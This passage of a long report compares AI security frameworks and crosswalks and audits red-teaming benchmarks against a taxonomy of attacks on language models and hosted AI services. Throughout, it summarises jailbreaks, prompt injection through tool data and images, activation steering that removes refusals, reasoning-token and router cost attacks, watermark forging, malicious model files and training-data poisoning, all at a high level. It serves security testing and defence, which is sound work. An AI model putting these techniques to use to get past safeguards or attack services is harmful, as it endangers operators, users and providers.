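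Two figures in the April package need similar care. The first is that 11 of the 21 data security risks (52%) begin in the layer that handles data. A list of data security risks would be expected to lean that way, so the figure is weak evidence about AI risks in general. The package also reports that removing human oversight raises the severity of the ten agentic risks by an average of 1.79 points on OWASP's scoring system and moves seven of them from high to critical. Those increases come from scoring each risk under two scenarios, so they reflect how much weight the scoring method gives to autonomy rather than a count of incidents.

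Readers who only need links from the LLM list can use a smaller alternative, the mappings in the appendix to its 2026 edition, which OWASP says it has expanded. Cyber Security News names eight targets: OWASP's agentic and data security lists, MITRE's ATLAS, ATT&CK and CWE, NIST's AI RMF and Generative AI Profile, and the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix. SC Media, apparently counting differently, reports nine, all of them external. The appendix has an advantage for the retailer's red team because the risks and the links belong to the same edition. The ATLAS side of the mappings will go out of date sooner, since MITRE releases a new version every month.

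### AIUC-1 and the agentic list

AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents, published by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. A company that sells an agent can use the certificate to show customers that it meets requirements in six domains: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Customers will want to know how many of the known risks of agents those requirements cover.

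OWASP's *AIUC-1* (25 May 2026) maps the AIUC-1 standard to the Top 10 for Agentic Applications in both directions. A certified company can look up which agentic risks its controls address, and a team starting from OWASP's list can find the relevant requirements. The document also identifies eight priority areas where AIUC-1 may need new or expanded requirements, and OWASP's summary names five of them. The table gives a plausible reading of each short label and the closest agentic risk, but both are interpretations.

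| Gap area | What a requirement might ask for | Closest agentic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Each agent has its own account, so that logs show which one issued a refund | ASI03, identity and privilege abuse |
| Runtime containment | Staff can restrict or stop an agent while it is working | ASI10, rogue agents |
| Architectural monitoring | Someone watches how agents and services affect each other, as well as each one separately | ASI08, cascading failures |
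| Supply chain attestation | Suppliers provide proof of where a model or tool came from and that nobody has altered it | ASI04, agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
| Schema controls | Tools and agents reject messages that do not follow a fixed format | ASI07, insecure inter-agent communication |

"New or expanded" could mean that AIUC-1 has no requirement in an area or that its requirement is too narrow, and a buyer would have to read the gap analysis to find out which. The publisher of AIUC-1 may also have changed the standard since May. Until the retailer has checked, it can also ask any supplier that presents an AIUC-1 certificate about the five areas. For instance, it could ask the supplier to show how staff would stop the agent halfway through a batch of refunds.

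This mapping is also a useful check on the larger crosswalk. In April, OWASP's matrix of 20 frameworks, including AIUC-1, against three source lists had a tick in all 60 cells. A month later, a closer comparison of AIUC-1 with the agentic list found eight areas that needed work. Both documents can be right, because a tick means only that a mapping file exists, not that the framework covers the risks on the list.

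### Recorded attacks against the LLM list

Most crosswalks compare the text of two documents. In *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks*, Ogbanufe and Agrawal (2026) instead coded 52 ATLAS case studies, each an account of an actual or demonstrated attack, against OWASP's LLM list. They used directed content analysis, in which coders start with a fixed set of categories (here the ten risks) and decide which ones each case fits. They presumably used the 2025 list, since the 2026 edition appeared only in August.

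The paper reports "substantial but uneven alignment" and three kinds of gap. Some OWASP categories are underrepresented in the ATLAS cases, some vulnerabilities are specific to one modality (a type of input such as text, images or sound), and attackers prepare in ways that the OWASP list does not cover.

A shortage of cases for an OWASP category is the hardest of these results to interpret. It could mean that attackers rarely exploit the weakness, that victims don't report it, or that MITRE hasn't written it up. The design of the two frameworks could also explain it. For example, OWASP's misinformation risk needs no attacker, so ATLAS, which collects attacks, will contain few examples of it however common the problem is. The retailer therefore shouldn't drop a risk from its test plan just because ATLAS has few cases.

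The gap in preparation is easier to explain, because OWASP writes mainly for developers, who can do little about an attacker training a substitute model on a private computer. A red team needs to know about that step because it affects how strong the eventual attack will be. Modality matters to both groups. If customers can send the retailer's assistant photographs of damaged goods, the testers should try hiding instructions in a photograph as well as in the text of an email.

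The abstract does not quantify "substantial" or "uneven", and the AMCIS conference published the paper in its category for emerging research. The study is therefore better evidence of where to look for gaps than of how large they are. ATLAS has also grown since Ogbanufe and Agrawal coded 52 case studies, as EC-Council's count, given earlier, is 57.

### Links between governance documents

NIST hosts crosswalks from its AI RMF to other governance documents, including ISO/IEC 42001. They help a compliance officer who has gathered evidence for one document reuse it for the other. For example, if a crosswalk linked MEASURE 2.7 of the AI RMF (evaluating security and resilience) to control A.6.2.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 (verification and validation), the officer could file one set of test records under both.

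A crosswalk of this kind will not reveal an untested attack, because neither document is meant to list attacks. If the retailer's records contain no test for indirect prompt injection, that test will be missing under both headings. To find the gap, the retailer has to compare its test records with a list of attacks, such as ATLAS.

### Cisco's comparison and the other vendors

Vendors also publish comparisons, which usually end by introducing the vendor's own framework. One example is *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025), from Cisco, which sells AI security products. The report assesses the existing frameworks, finds that each covers only part of the field, and offers a taxonomy to replace them. The table groups its scores on seven dimensions.

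| Framework | Scored "yes" | Scored "partial" | Scored "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | AI security | Life-cycle scope; supply chain | Content safety; multiple agents and tools; multiple modalities; unified integration |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Life-cycle scope | The other six | None |
| OWASP | AI security | Life-cycle scope; multiple agents and tools; supply chain | Content safety; multiple modalities; unified integration |
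| Industry | None | The other six | Unified integration |
| Cisco | All seven | None | None |

Cisco's framework gets "yes" on all seven dimensions and none of the others gets more than one, largely because of the choice of dimensions. Chang and colleagues say they designed the framework around five principles, including combining security threats with harmful content, covering the whole life cycle, handling multiple agents and handling multiple modalities. Five of the seven dimensions measure these four qualities. A comparison by MITRE might have included evidence of real use, on which ATLAS would do well because it records whether an attacker has used a technique. The report also gives no rule for telling "partial" from "yes", so another reader could not repeat the scoring.

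The criticisms of ATLAS need a separate check because ATLAS changes quickly and the comparison does not specify which release Cisco assessed. The table compares the criticisms with what ATLAS contained in 2026.

| Cisco's criticism | ATLAS in 2026 | Does it still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| It does not cover multiple agents and tools | It has entries on poisoning an agent's context and on making an agent waste money through tool calls | Not for tools; possibly for groups of agents |
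| It does not cover multiple modalities | It applies to image classifiers and other systems without a language model | Only if "multiple" means attacks that combine several types of input |
| It does not cover content safety | It catalogues what attackers do, and has no list of harmful kinds of output | Yes, by design |
| It does not prescribe controls | It includes 35 mitigations, by EC-Council's count | No, although it leaves out governance practices |
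| It relies on documented attacks | Even the lowest maturity level requires that researchers have made the technique work | Yes, by design |

On this evidence, two of the five criticisms describe deliberate limits of ATLAS, and the one about controls is wrong as stated. Whether the other two are right depends on what Cisco means by its terms. The complaint about controls is also odd coming from Cisco, because Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their first release does not comprehensively map its own objectives to controls.

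The taxonomy is still useful because a red team can turn its detail into tests. It has 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques, and it describes at length matters that shorter lists handle in a line. Under impersonation, for example, it describes an attacker who registers a malicious tool with the same name as a legitimate database tool but a higher priority, so that agents call the malicious one. Two companion lists cover 14 threats to the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to outside tools, and 22 threats to the supply chain. Cisco maps each threat to the main taxonomy and gives its severity and a mitigation.

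Chang and colleagues call the framework "the most comprehensive AI threat taxonomy to date", but 25 of its 112 subtechniques are kinds of harmful content, such as hate speech or unauthorised medical advice, rather than ways of attacking a system. Without them, the framework has 127 techniques and subtechniques, against roughly 170 in ATLAS. Some publishers divide attacks more finely than others, so these totals don't show which framework covers more ground.

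Cisco's links to laws and standards are much looser than the links within its own taxonomy. The report connects goal hijacking, in which an attacker redirects an AI system, to the Budapest Convention's articles on illegal access and on interference with data and systems. It also connects the taxonomy as a whole to Articles 9, 15 and 17 of the EU AI Act. These links are examples of where a law is relevant, and Cisco warns users to assess compliance themselves. Under NIST's method, they would count as a concept crosswalk at most.

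The comparison gives Google and Microsoft only a few lines each and puts them in the same "Industry" row as OpenAI and Anthropic. One score for four companies is of little use to a team considering one of them, particularly as their documents are so different. According to Chang and colleagues, Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) addresses risks that include data poisoning, prompt injection, theft of or tampering with a model, and insecure output. All of these have at least a partial counterpart in OWASP's LLM lists, so a team that already uses those lists will probably find SAIF more useful for Google's approach to defence than for new attacks. Cisco's discussion of Microsoft covers the Responsible AI Standard, which sets out six principles such as fairness and accountability, and Counterfit, a tool for testing AI systems against attack. It omits Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures, which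 would have been a closer match for Cisco's own taxonomy.

### Six checks to run on any crosswalk

A reader can learn a lot about a crosswalk in an hour without redoing any of the mapping. In the checks below, the reader is the retailer's red team.

**Versions.** The crosswalk should give the edition of every framework on both sides. OWASP's April package links the reconnaissance stage of one attack tool to LLM07 without giving the edition. LLM07 was system prompt leakage in the 2025 list, but number seven in the 2026 list is misinformation, so a team with the newer list would check the assistant for false answers when it should be trying to extract hidden instructions. Including each entry's name with its number also helps. In Cisco's report, AITech-1.3 is "Multi-Agent Prompt Injection" in the main text and "Goal Manipulation" in the appendix, and readers would miss the conflict if a table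 gave only the identifier.

**Direction.** The crosswalk should state which framework it starts from and whether anyone has checked the links in reverse. For example, FINOS's *Gen AI*, a catalogue of security controls from an open-source foundation for the finance industry, links its controls to a set of rules for detecting attacks and calls the mapping "one-way and lossy". Readers therefore know not to infer from a detection rule that the linked control is in place.

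Each link in a crosswalk should state the type of relationship, or at least include a sentence about what the two entries share. FINOS explains that its detection rules are adjacent to the intent of a control, not equivalent to it, which is more informative than a tick. Where a crosswalk gives no types, the red team can sort the table by control. If one control is linked to every risk, as A.5.2 apparently is in OWASP's ISO/IEC 42001 file for agents, the team can set those links aside when choosing what to test.

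A crosswalk should name the people who coded its links, and ideally a second person has coded a sample. A very large number of links is a warning sign. TheArtOfService has advertised more than 820,000 mappings. At one minute each, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need almost seven years to read them, so software must have produced most of them, and the red team should treat them as suggestions. Named authors are not enough. Cisco's report lists five but does not say who scored the frameworks or whether they scored them separately.

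**Empty cells.** A careful mapper will find pairs that have nothing in common, and the crosswalk should show them as empty cells. A quick check is to look up a pair that should be empty. OWASP describes its April file on PCI DSS, the security standard for payment card data, as giving requirements for each LLM vulnerability. That would include misinformation, which has no obvious connection with protecting card numbers. If the file has a link there, the reason beside it will show how weak a connection the mapper accepted.

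**Date of last change.** The date should come with a record of what changed. One of TheArtOfService's pages gives totals of 693 frameworks and more than 820,000 mappings. Another gives totals of 700 frameworks but just over 323,000 mappings, and neither page has a date. If the second page is newer, the total has fallen by about half a million mappings. The company may have had a good reason, such as removing duplicates or weak links, but a customer who had copied a table from the first page would need to know whether any of its rows had been removed.

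## Attack classes that guides and tests leave out

A crosswalk compares frameworks only with one another, so it cannot reveal an attack that all of them omit. Finding one requires a separate reference list of attacks. The research literature is an obvious source for this list because it describes attacks in far more detail than most frameworks do. Someone has to collect the papers, extract the attacks, merge different names for the same attack, and group attacks with the same target and mechanism into classes. Coverage is then the share of those classes that a framework or test covers.

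The problems researchers choose to study may not be the ones that occur most often. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) classifies 133 incidents reported between May and November 2025. About 61% were misuse, which includes deepfakes, disinformation and prompt injection, and 27% were unreliable outputs, which need no attacker. A list built from papers on attacks would omit almost all of that 27%. Such a list can show which published attacks go untested, but not how much harm they cause.

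### A reference list from 932 papers

*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) audits six public benchmarks against a reference list built from 932 papers. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The 932 papers date from early 2023 to April 2026, and all come from a database of attacks on language models that the testing-tool maker Promptfoo runs.

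Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted 6,366 mentions of specific attacks from 863 papers and found none in the other 69. Merging different names for the same attack reduced these to 2,521 groups. Gemini then sorted about 95% of the groups into a taxonomy by meaning, and simple name matching handled the rest. The team reviewed and dropped 161 groups that did not fit the taxonomy, mostly because they were not attacks or were out of scope.

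The taxonomy has 507 leaves, or most detailed categories, of which 430 are types of attack and 77 are methods for generating attacks. Only 401 contain an attack from the papers. The team added the other 106 from other security literature or by reasoning about what an attacker could do, such as hiding instructions in a calendar invitation.

Each leaf has a place in a matrix of four targets and six techniques. The targets come from STRIDE, an established checklist of six kinds of threat to software. If an attack succeeds when the model produces harmful text, its target is safety bypass. If the model has to take an action, such as running code or calling a tool, the target is system and tool hijacking. The other two targets are information exfiltration and service disruption. Iyer and colleagues define each technique by the defence it gets past:

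- Instructional attacks override the developer's instructions.
- Persuasion gets around safety training, for example through role play.
- Obfuscation hides a request from filters, for example by encoding it.
- Cross-modal attacks use images, sound or video to avoid safeguards built for text.
- Indirect injection plants instructions in outside data.
- Model internals attacks exploit how the model computes or what it has memorised.

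The table gives the number of leaves in each cell and the main benchmarks that test it: HarmBench (H), InjecAgent (I) and AgentDojo (A).

| Target | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bypass | 78 (H, partly) | 108 (H) | 125 (H) | 53 (H, partly) | 0 | 13 | 377 |
| System and tool hijacking | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (I, A) | 0 | 68 |
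| Information exfiltration | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (I, A) | 13 | 35 |
| Service disruption | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 27 |

The matrix has no rows for two of STRIDE's six threats, spoofing (pretending to be someone else) and repudiation (hiding who did what), so it cannot show a gap in either area. Iyer and colleagues leave them out because they consider them inapplicable to attacks on a model in use. That is doubtful for agents. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a chapter of a separate OWASP guide to AI threats and controls, advises testers to check whether one agent can impersonate another and whether an agent can suppress its own logs.

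### How far to trust the list

Two experts checked a sample of 200 of Gemini's classifications by meaning, and Iyer and colleagues report 92% accuracy, but that figure depends on how strict the expert is. On 115 attacks that both experts coded separately, one accepted 92% of Gemini's answers and the other 72%, mainly because the stricter expert wanted a more specific leaf. They agreed much more on which cell an attack belongs in, with a kappa of 0.84. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reclassified the 200 attacks, it chose the same cell as Gemini 80.5% of the time.

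The smaller rows are less certain than these averages suggest. The two experts chose different cells for six of the 15 information disclosure attacks they both coded, and for four of the 15 service disruption attacks. Gemini's extraction also missed some lesser-known attacks. In 13 papers that an expert read in full, it found 76 of the 85 attacks and invented none. These errors do not directly affect the benchmark audit, because the team placed the benchmarks on the matrix by hand.

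The list also covers only English-language papers on the preprint server arXiv, and only inference-time attacks, which target a finished model in use. All four authors work for Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in finding gaps. They have released their data and code, so others can repeat the count.

Iyer and colleagues also checked their collection of papers against the references in an independent survey. The survey cited 26 attack papers within their scope, and only eight were in the collection. The taxonomy still included the techniques from the other 18, because papers in the collection cite them. The taxonomy is therefore probably more complete than the collection it was built from.

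The paper's argument about selection bias is weaker. If the database overrepresents popular topics such as jailbreaks, other attacks make up a larger share of the full literature than the database suggests. The paper concludes the opposite, that neglected topics must be even more neglected than they appear.

### Recounting the benchmarks

HarmBench applies 18 attack methods to 510 harmful behaviours. InjecAgent, with 1,054 cases, and AgentDojo, with 629, plant hostile instructions in the data that an agent's tools return. Together, these three benchmarks cover six of the 24 cells. The other three, AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, add no cells because they test only safety bypass by obfuscation and persuasion, which HarmBench already covers.

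The two agent benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, test the same two cells, so each can serve as a check on the other. Iyer and colleagues write that the three main benchmarks have no cells in common, but only HarmBench shares none with the other two. They also write that no benchmark covers the growing research on tool hijacking and data theft, although their own table shows that InjecAgent and AgentDojo do.

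One of the two shared cells, information exfiltration by indirect injection, has no leaves, even though 544 of InjecAgent's 1,054 cases belong there. So does EchoLeak, the data theft cited in OWASP's agentic list. The cell is probably empty because of how the team sorted the attacks, since 45 of the 49 indirect injection leaves are under hijacking.

Known attacks also exist for at least two of the other four empty cells. The papers describe video patches that make a model produce more than 200 times as much text. These would fit the cell for service disruption by cross-modal attack, but the pipeline put them in neighbouring cells. Iyer and colleagues also mention demonstrated attacks that hide a jailbreak in outside content, but they leave that cell empty because the attack has to get past two defences.

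The choice of denominator affects the coverage figure less than one might expect:

| What counts | Reached | Total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cells | 6 | 24 | 25% |
| Cells with leaves | 5 | 19 | 26% |
| Cells with leaves or a known attack | 6 | 22 | 27% |
| All cells, without partial coverage | 4 | 24 | 17% |
| Cells with leaves, without partial coverage | 3 | 19 | 16% |
| Leaves in the cells reached | 409 | 507 | 81% |

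Fourteen cells have leaves but no benchmark. Seven are in the service disruption row or the model internals column, the two gaps that Iyer and colleagues emphasise. The other seven, with 45 leaves, involve hijacking tools or extracting information without planting anything in outside data. In the retailer's case, a customer might type a message that gets the assistant to issue a refund or reveal its hidden instructions. Any customer can try that, so the retailer should probably test it before the more exotic attacks.

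The 81% in the last row is high because most leaves concern safety bypass, which HarmBench tests. Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells, since the number of leaves reflects how much researchers have written about a subject. But counting cells gives service disruption by obfuscation, which has one leaf, the same weight as safety bypass by obfuscation, which has 125.

Both ways of measuring coverage are also generous, because a single attack method in a cell counts as at least partial coverage. The four cells that HarmBench reaches contain 364 leaves. If each of its 18 methods matched one leaf, HarmBench would reach about 5% of them. The real share may be higher, since some methods generate many kinds of prompt, but HarmBench can reach a cell without testing everything in it.

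The coverage percentage also depends on how the matrix is divided. Splitting rows or columns can raise it, although Iyer and colleagues claim that doing so can only lower it. For example, if they split indirect injection into one column for web pages and one for emails, and the agent benchmarks tested both, coverage would rise from 6 of 24 cells (25%) to 8 of 28 (29%).

### Why service disruption and model internals go untested

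All six benchmarks score what a model writes or does, so they can miss attacks on availability, which can succeed while the answer stays correct. Iyer and colleagues cite OverThink, which makes reasoning models produce up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) without changing the answer. ThinkTrap cut a service to 1% of its normal capacity with five requests a minute. CatAttack, which adds irrelevant phrases to a question, tripled the error rate and pushed 42% of queries more than 50% over their token budget.

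A benchmark for these attacks would have to record tokens, response time, cost and correctness for every request. It would also have to specify how many requests the attacker can send and how much load the defender can handle, because a service that survives five requests a minute may fail at 500.

Service disruption may be less neglected than the paper suggests. One of the paper's sources for the category, BenchOverflow, measures how much excess text models produce in response to ordinary prompts. It is at least close to a benchmark, but it is not among the six in the audit. Service disruption also has only the third-highest rate of new attacks in the paper's figures, at 34.3%, behind decoding manipulation at 41.5% and information disclosure at 39.6%, although the paper describes its rate as the highest. The missing measurements are a better reason to start with service disruption than its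 rate of new attacks.

Attacks on a model's internals go untested for different reasons. In activation steering, the attacker changes the values a model computes internally as it runs. One such attack cut Vicuna-7B's refusal rate for harmful requests from 82% to 2%. The attacker needs control of the running model, so a retailer that rents a model through a supplier's interface has little reason to test for this attack. The supplier, or anyone who releases a model for download, has much more reason to test for it.

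At least 27 of the column's 33 leaves do not require access to a model's weights or hardware, since Iyer and colleagues count only six leaves in the whole taxonomy that do. One example is an attack on routers, which save money by sending easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. Researchers found short prefixes that made open-source routers send 88% to 100% of the affected queries to the expensive model. On one commercial service, costs rose up to eightfold. A retailer that uses a router could test for this by sending ordinary messages and checking its bill. Side-channel attacks, including those on inference software that several customers share, require measurements of timing or network traffic instead.

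Testing attacks that bypass a model's safety measures through its internals would take less new work than testing service disruption. Researchers have already scored these bypass attacks on the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, so the benchmarks lack only the attack methods.

### Where the guides stand on the same matrix

Iyer and colleagues audited benchmarks, not guides. OWASP and MITRE do not use this matrix, so the next table places their entries by interpreting titles and short descriptions. It sorts entries only by the four targets, because most describe a goal or a weakness without specifying a technique. The table uses the AI Exchange's testing chapter instead of OWASP's GenAI Red Teaming Guide, which mainly covers planning and running an exercise. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) lists most of the ATLAS identifiers.

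| Target | OWASP LLM list, 2026 | ATLAS | OWASP AI Testing Guide | AI Exchange testing chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bypass | Prompt injection | AML.T0054, jailbreak | AITG-APP-05, unsafe outputs; AITG-APP-12, toxic output | Prompt injection procedure, including harmful content |
| System and tool hijacking | Prompt injection; excessive agency; improper output handling | AML.T0051, prompt injection | AITG-APP-02, indirect prompt injection; AITG-APP-06, limits on agents; AITG-INF-03, plugin boundaries | Injection through every outside input; hostile tool calls |
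| Information exfiltration | Sensitive information disclosure; hidden context exposure | AML.T0024, exfiltration through the inference API; AML.T0056, system prompt extraction; AML.T0057, data leakage | AITG-APP-03, data leaks; AITG-APP-07, prompt disclosure; AITG-APP-09, model extraction | Access to documents across users; recovery of text from embeddings |
| Service disruption | Unbounded consumption | AML.T0029, denial of service; AML.T0034, cost harvesting | AITG-INF-02, resource exhaustion | Oversized or malformed documents, with a check on availability |

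Every guide has an entry for all four targets, but the six benchmarks cover only three. The clearest gap is resource exhaustion, which OWASP's LLM list and ATLAS both include but none of the six benchmarks tests.

Tests do exist outside the benchmarks. OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* (2025) offers 32 repeatable tests, including one for resource exhaustion. Giskard's *Denial Of Service*, the documentation for a commercial testing tool, describes a probe that tries to make an agent produce excessively long answers or use too much computing power. The unofficial *LLM Top 10 Pentest Playbook* offers test material for the ten 2025 risks, including unbounded consumption. A retailer can use such tools to find out whether its own assistant has the weakness, but it lacks a shared benchmark for comparing the result with those of other products.

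The AI Testing Guide also covers part of the model internals column. AITG-MOD-04 tests for membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. The AI Exchange adds a test in which someone with a copy of a retrieval system's stored vectors tries to reconstruct the original documents. Neither attack appears in the six benchmarks. Activation steering does not appear in any title in the AI Testing Guide or on the LLM list.

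Broad entries can hide untested techniques. About half of the leaves (254 of 507) fall under persuasion and obfuscation, yet guides usually group both under "prompt injection". A tester who tries ten blunt commands could mark prompt injection as tested without attempting either technique. OWASP AI Exchange reduces this risk by telling testers to check that attacks include overridden instructions, confused roles and encoding tricks. It also tells them to vary the wording and format and to run conversations over several turns, since an attack that fails in one message may succeed later.

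The AI Exchange's prompt injection procedure defines failure, which puts it at the tested level. The system fails if the harm is unacceptable given how likely an attacker is to use the input. This rule leaves a lot to judgement, so two testers could see the same wrong refund and disagree on whether the system failed, unless the retailer had set a limit beforehand.

The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* says the LLM list is intentionally incomplete because its purpose is to raise awareness of the most important risks. OWASP did not intend it to be a full test plan. By contrast, the AI Exchange's testing chapter tells agent testers to report as a finding any threat category they did not test.

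### Cross-modal attacks

Cross-modal attacks account for 61 leaves, 53 for safety bypass and eight for tool hijacking. Of the six benchmarks, only HarmBench tests them. It uses two methods, one that adds an adversarial patch to an image and one that puts the text of a harmful request into a picture. Iyer and colleagues rate this coverage "partial", which may be slightly harsh. They give full coverage for five or more methods or for a dedicated suite, and HarmBench's 110 behaviours for these methods could qualify as a suite.

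No benchmark tests the eight hijacking leaves. If the retailer's assistant accepts photographs of damaged goods, an instruction printed on a parcel label might trigger a refund. A good HarmBench score would not rule this out, because it would show only that certain images did not make the model produce harmful text.

The guides name multimodal attacks less clearly than the other attack classes. Kiribuchi and colleagues note that OWASP's 2025 list includes concerns about multimodal input, but neither that list nor the 2026 list has a separate entry for it. No test title in the AI Testing Guide mentions images or sound. The guide's test for evasion attacks may come closest, since evasion includes altering an image so that a model misreads it. A crosswalk that links only titles would therefore miss most of this class.

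### Training-phase attacks and the comparison with NIST

Iyer and colleagues excluded attacks on training, such as data poisoning, because attackers need different access to carry them out. They instructed Gemini to reject such attacks, but it extracted 414 types from the papers anyway, which the team published separately from the taxonomy. Given that instruction, 414 is presumably an incomplete count and a poor basis for a coverage figure.

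The guides cover poisoning better than the benchmarks do. OWASP's LLM list has an entry for data and model poisoning, and the AI Testing Guide has separate tests for poisoned training sets and poisoned fine-tuning data. None of the benchmark methods that Iyer and colleagues describe involves tampering with training. The AI Exchange recommends checking for poisoning by comparing a model's answers with the expected ones, which can reveal general damage but may miss a backdoor that activates only when a particular phrase appears.

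Kiribuchi and colleagues, of the Japan AI Safety Institute and Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency, group known attacks, including attacks on training, into eleven types. They compare these types with NIST AI 100-2 E2025 and with ATLAS as it stood in mid-2025. Two types, code injection and adversarial fine-tuning, have no counterpart in NIST's taxonomy. The table shows the attacks missing from one or both frameworks.

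| Attack | What the attacker does | NIST counterpart | ATLAS counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | Hides code in a model file that someone else downloads | None | AML.T0011.000 and AML.T0018.001 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Trains a model further to remove safeguards or recover training data | None | None |
| Rowhammer | Flips bits in physical memory to steal or damage a model | Model extraction | None |
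| Prompt stealing | Works out someone's prompt from the output, such as a generated image | Data extraction | None |
| Attribute inference | Works out a missing fact about a person in the training data | Reconstruction | None |
| Property inference | Works out a statistic about the whole training set | Property inference | None |

Code injection is a practical concern for any team that downloads models, because the attacker can take over the computer that loads the file. A red team that took its list of attacks only from NIST could miss it, but ATLAS has two entries for it. Adversarial fine-tuning mostly concerns companies that let customers train their models further. It differs from the poisoned fine-tuning data in OWASP's test because the attacker does the training instead of corrupting someone else's.

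The comparison covers identifiers, so NIST's text may discuss an attack that has no identifier. A link can also overstate how much two entries overlap. For example, Kiribuchi and colleagues match Rowhammer with model extraction, but they also describe using Rowhammer to make a model malfunction, which extraction does not cover. Both frameworks have changed since the comparison, so the retailer should check the current versions before assuming these gaps remain.

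Kiribuchi and colleagues took most of the attacks on their list from existing surveys and frameworks, including NIST's, then added methods from five recent conference papers. Those five papers supply all the examples of code injection and adversarial fine-tuning. Without them, the comparison would have found no attack missing from NIST. A team with little time could do something similar by reading a few recent papers about its own kind of system and checking whether the frameworks it uses include each attack.

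### How names distort the count

Researchers often use different names for the same attack. The best-known example is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which searches for a string of odd-looking characters that, when added to a harmful request, makes a model comply. Iyer and colleagues found it under 29 names in 376 papers. Another attack, AutoDAN, had 11 names in 259 papers.

Suppose a reference list covers ten attacks. It lists GCG under all 29 of its names and the other nine attacks under one name each, so it has 38 rows. The table shows how two test suites would score before and after merging GCG's names into one row.

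| Test suite | Coverage of 38 names | Coverage of 10 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only GCG | 29 of 38 (76%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Tests everything except GCG | 9 of 38 (24%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |

Merging too many techniques into one leaf causes the opposite error, because a test of any one of them could mark the whole leaf as covered. In the taxonomy, 60 leaves each contain ten or more different techniques, and the largest contains 126 attacks that alter images. Iyer and colleagues recommend splitting this largest leaf into four groups, including adversarial patches and tricks with typography. The split would not change the number of cells that benchmarks reach, but it would change any count of leaves.

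Iyer and colleagues wrote more than 50 sets of merging rules by hand, including one that keeps GCG from being merged into the general term "gradient-based". They still list GCG and the adversarial suffix it produces as separate attack groups, because one is a method and the other is its product. That is reasonable for a catalogue, but a tester who runs GCG once would get credit for two groups.

The frameworks have the same problem. Kiribuchi and colleagues point out that NIST gives model poisoning three identifiers, depending on the type of system and the attacker's goal. They also consider NIST's entries for indirect prompt injection and misaligned outputs to be two descriptions of the same attack. They treat jailbreaks as a form of prompt injection, while ATLAS lists the two separately. One test at the retailer could therefore count once or twice, depending on the framework.

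Category names are also unreliable. Huwyler puts prompt injection under "Misuse" and denial of service under "Adversarial", next to evasion attacks. Matching that taxonomy to the matrix by its headings would separate attacks that belong together. Whoever maps the taxonomy has to compare what the attacker does and what the attack achieves, and keep a list of the names treated as equivalent. Anyone who disagrees with a merge can then undo it and recalculate the coverage figure.

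## Deployment layers the frameworks leave out

Two attacks with the same target can pass through parts of a product that different companies run. The retailer writes the code for its assistant, but it probably rents the model from a provider whose servers also handle requests from thousands of other customers. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo et al., 2026) examines this kind of hosted service. It divides the service into five layers, sorts 120 research papers by layer and security goal, and checks which goals seven groups of frameworks and regulations cover. Its main finding is that no framework requires providers to let customers verify which model answered a request or whether the token count on the bill is right.

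### Five layers and the boundaries between them

Each layer has its own weak points:

1. **Model supply** comprises the training data, the model and any versions adapted for particular customers. Researchers who scanned Hugging Face, a public library of models, found 91 models that run malicious code when someone loads them.
2. **The inference runtime** is the software that runs the model on shared processors and stores some of its work for reuse. Another customer of the same provider can time the responses to work out what other people have typed.
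3. **Interface and metering** covers the gateway that identifies callers, limits their requests, returns answers and counts tokens for the bill. A dishonest provider or reseller can charge for tokens that the model never used.
4. **Context assembly** is the application code that combines the developer's instructions, the user's message and any retrieved documents into one prompt. In one experiment, attackers planted five texts per targeted question in a knowledge base of millions of documents, and about 90% of the attacks succeeded.
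5. **Output** includes the answers that users see, the actions that tools carry out and any text that leaves the system. Some providers add a watermark, a statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written. By querying such a service, an attacker can learn enough to forge the watermark on other text or remove it.

A trust boundary separates parties that have no reason to trust each other. Zhou and colleagues identify five. Four separate the provider from its suppliers, customers who share a runtime from each other, callers from the interface, and the customer from the provider. The fifth, which is not enforced, separates the developer's instructions, the user's message and outside content within the prompt.

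In a typical rented service, the provider runs the first three layers and the retailer runs context assembly. If the retailer hosts the model on its own servers, it also becomes responsible for the runtime. If it buys access through a reseller, the reseller can also read its prompts or switch the model.

An attack can also cross several boundaries. A web page with hidden instructions could get the assistant to send its context to an outside address, while another customer recovers the assistant's system prompt from cache timing. Fixing either weakness leaves the other open. Only seven of the 120 studies span more than one layer, and none tests whether defences at different layers work together. For example, none checks whether hardware that hides prompts from the provider still lets a shared cache leak them to other customers.

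### Service integrity

Zhou and colleagues define six security goals for a hosted service:

| Goal | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Model and application confidentiality | The model's weights and the developer's system prompt stay private |
| User and data confidentiality | Prompts, outputs and training data stay private |
| Behavioural integrity | The model follows its provider's policy and gives the developer's instructions priority over the user's |
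| Service integrity | The customer gets the model and the bill that the contract promises |
| Availability and cost | The service keeps responding at a bounded cost, even under attack |
| Accountability and provenance | People can trace outputs to their source and audit the model's behaviour |

Service integrity is the least familiar of these, and Zhou and colleagues give it a formal definition. For every request x in an agreed workload, two conditions must hold:

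D(S(x), M*(x)) ≤ ε and c(S, x) = π(τ_S(x))

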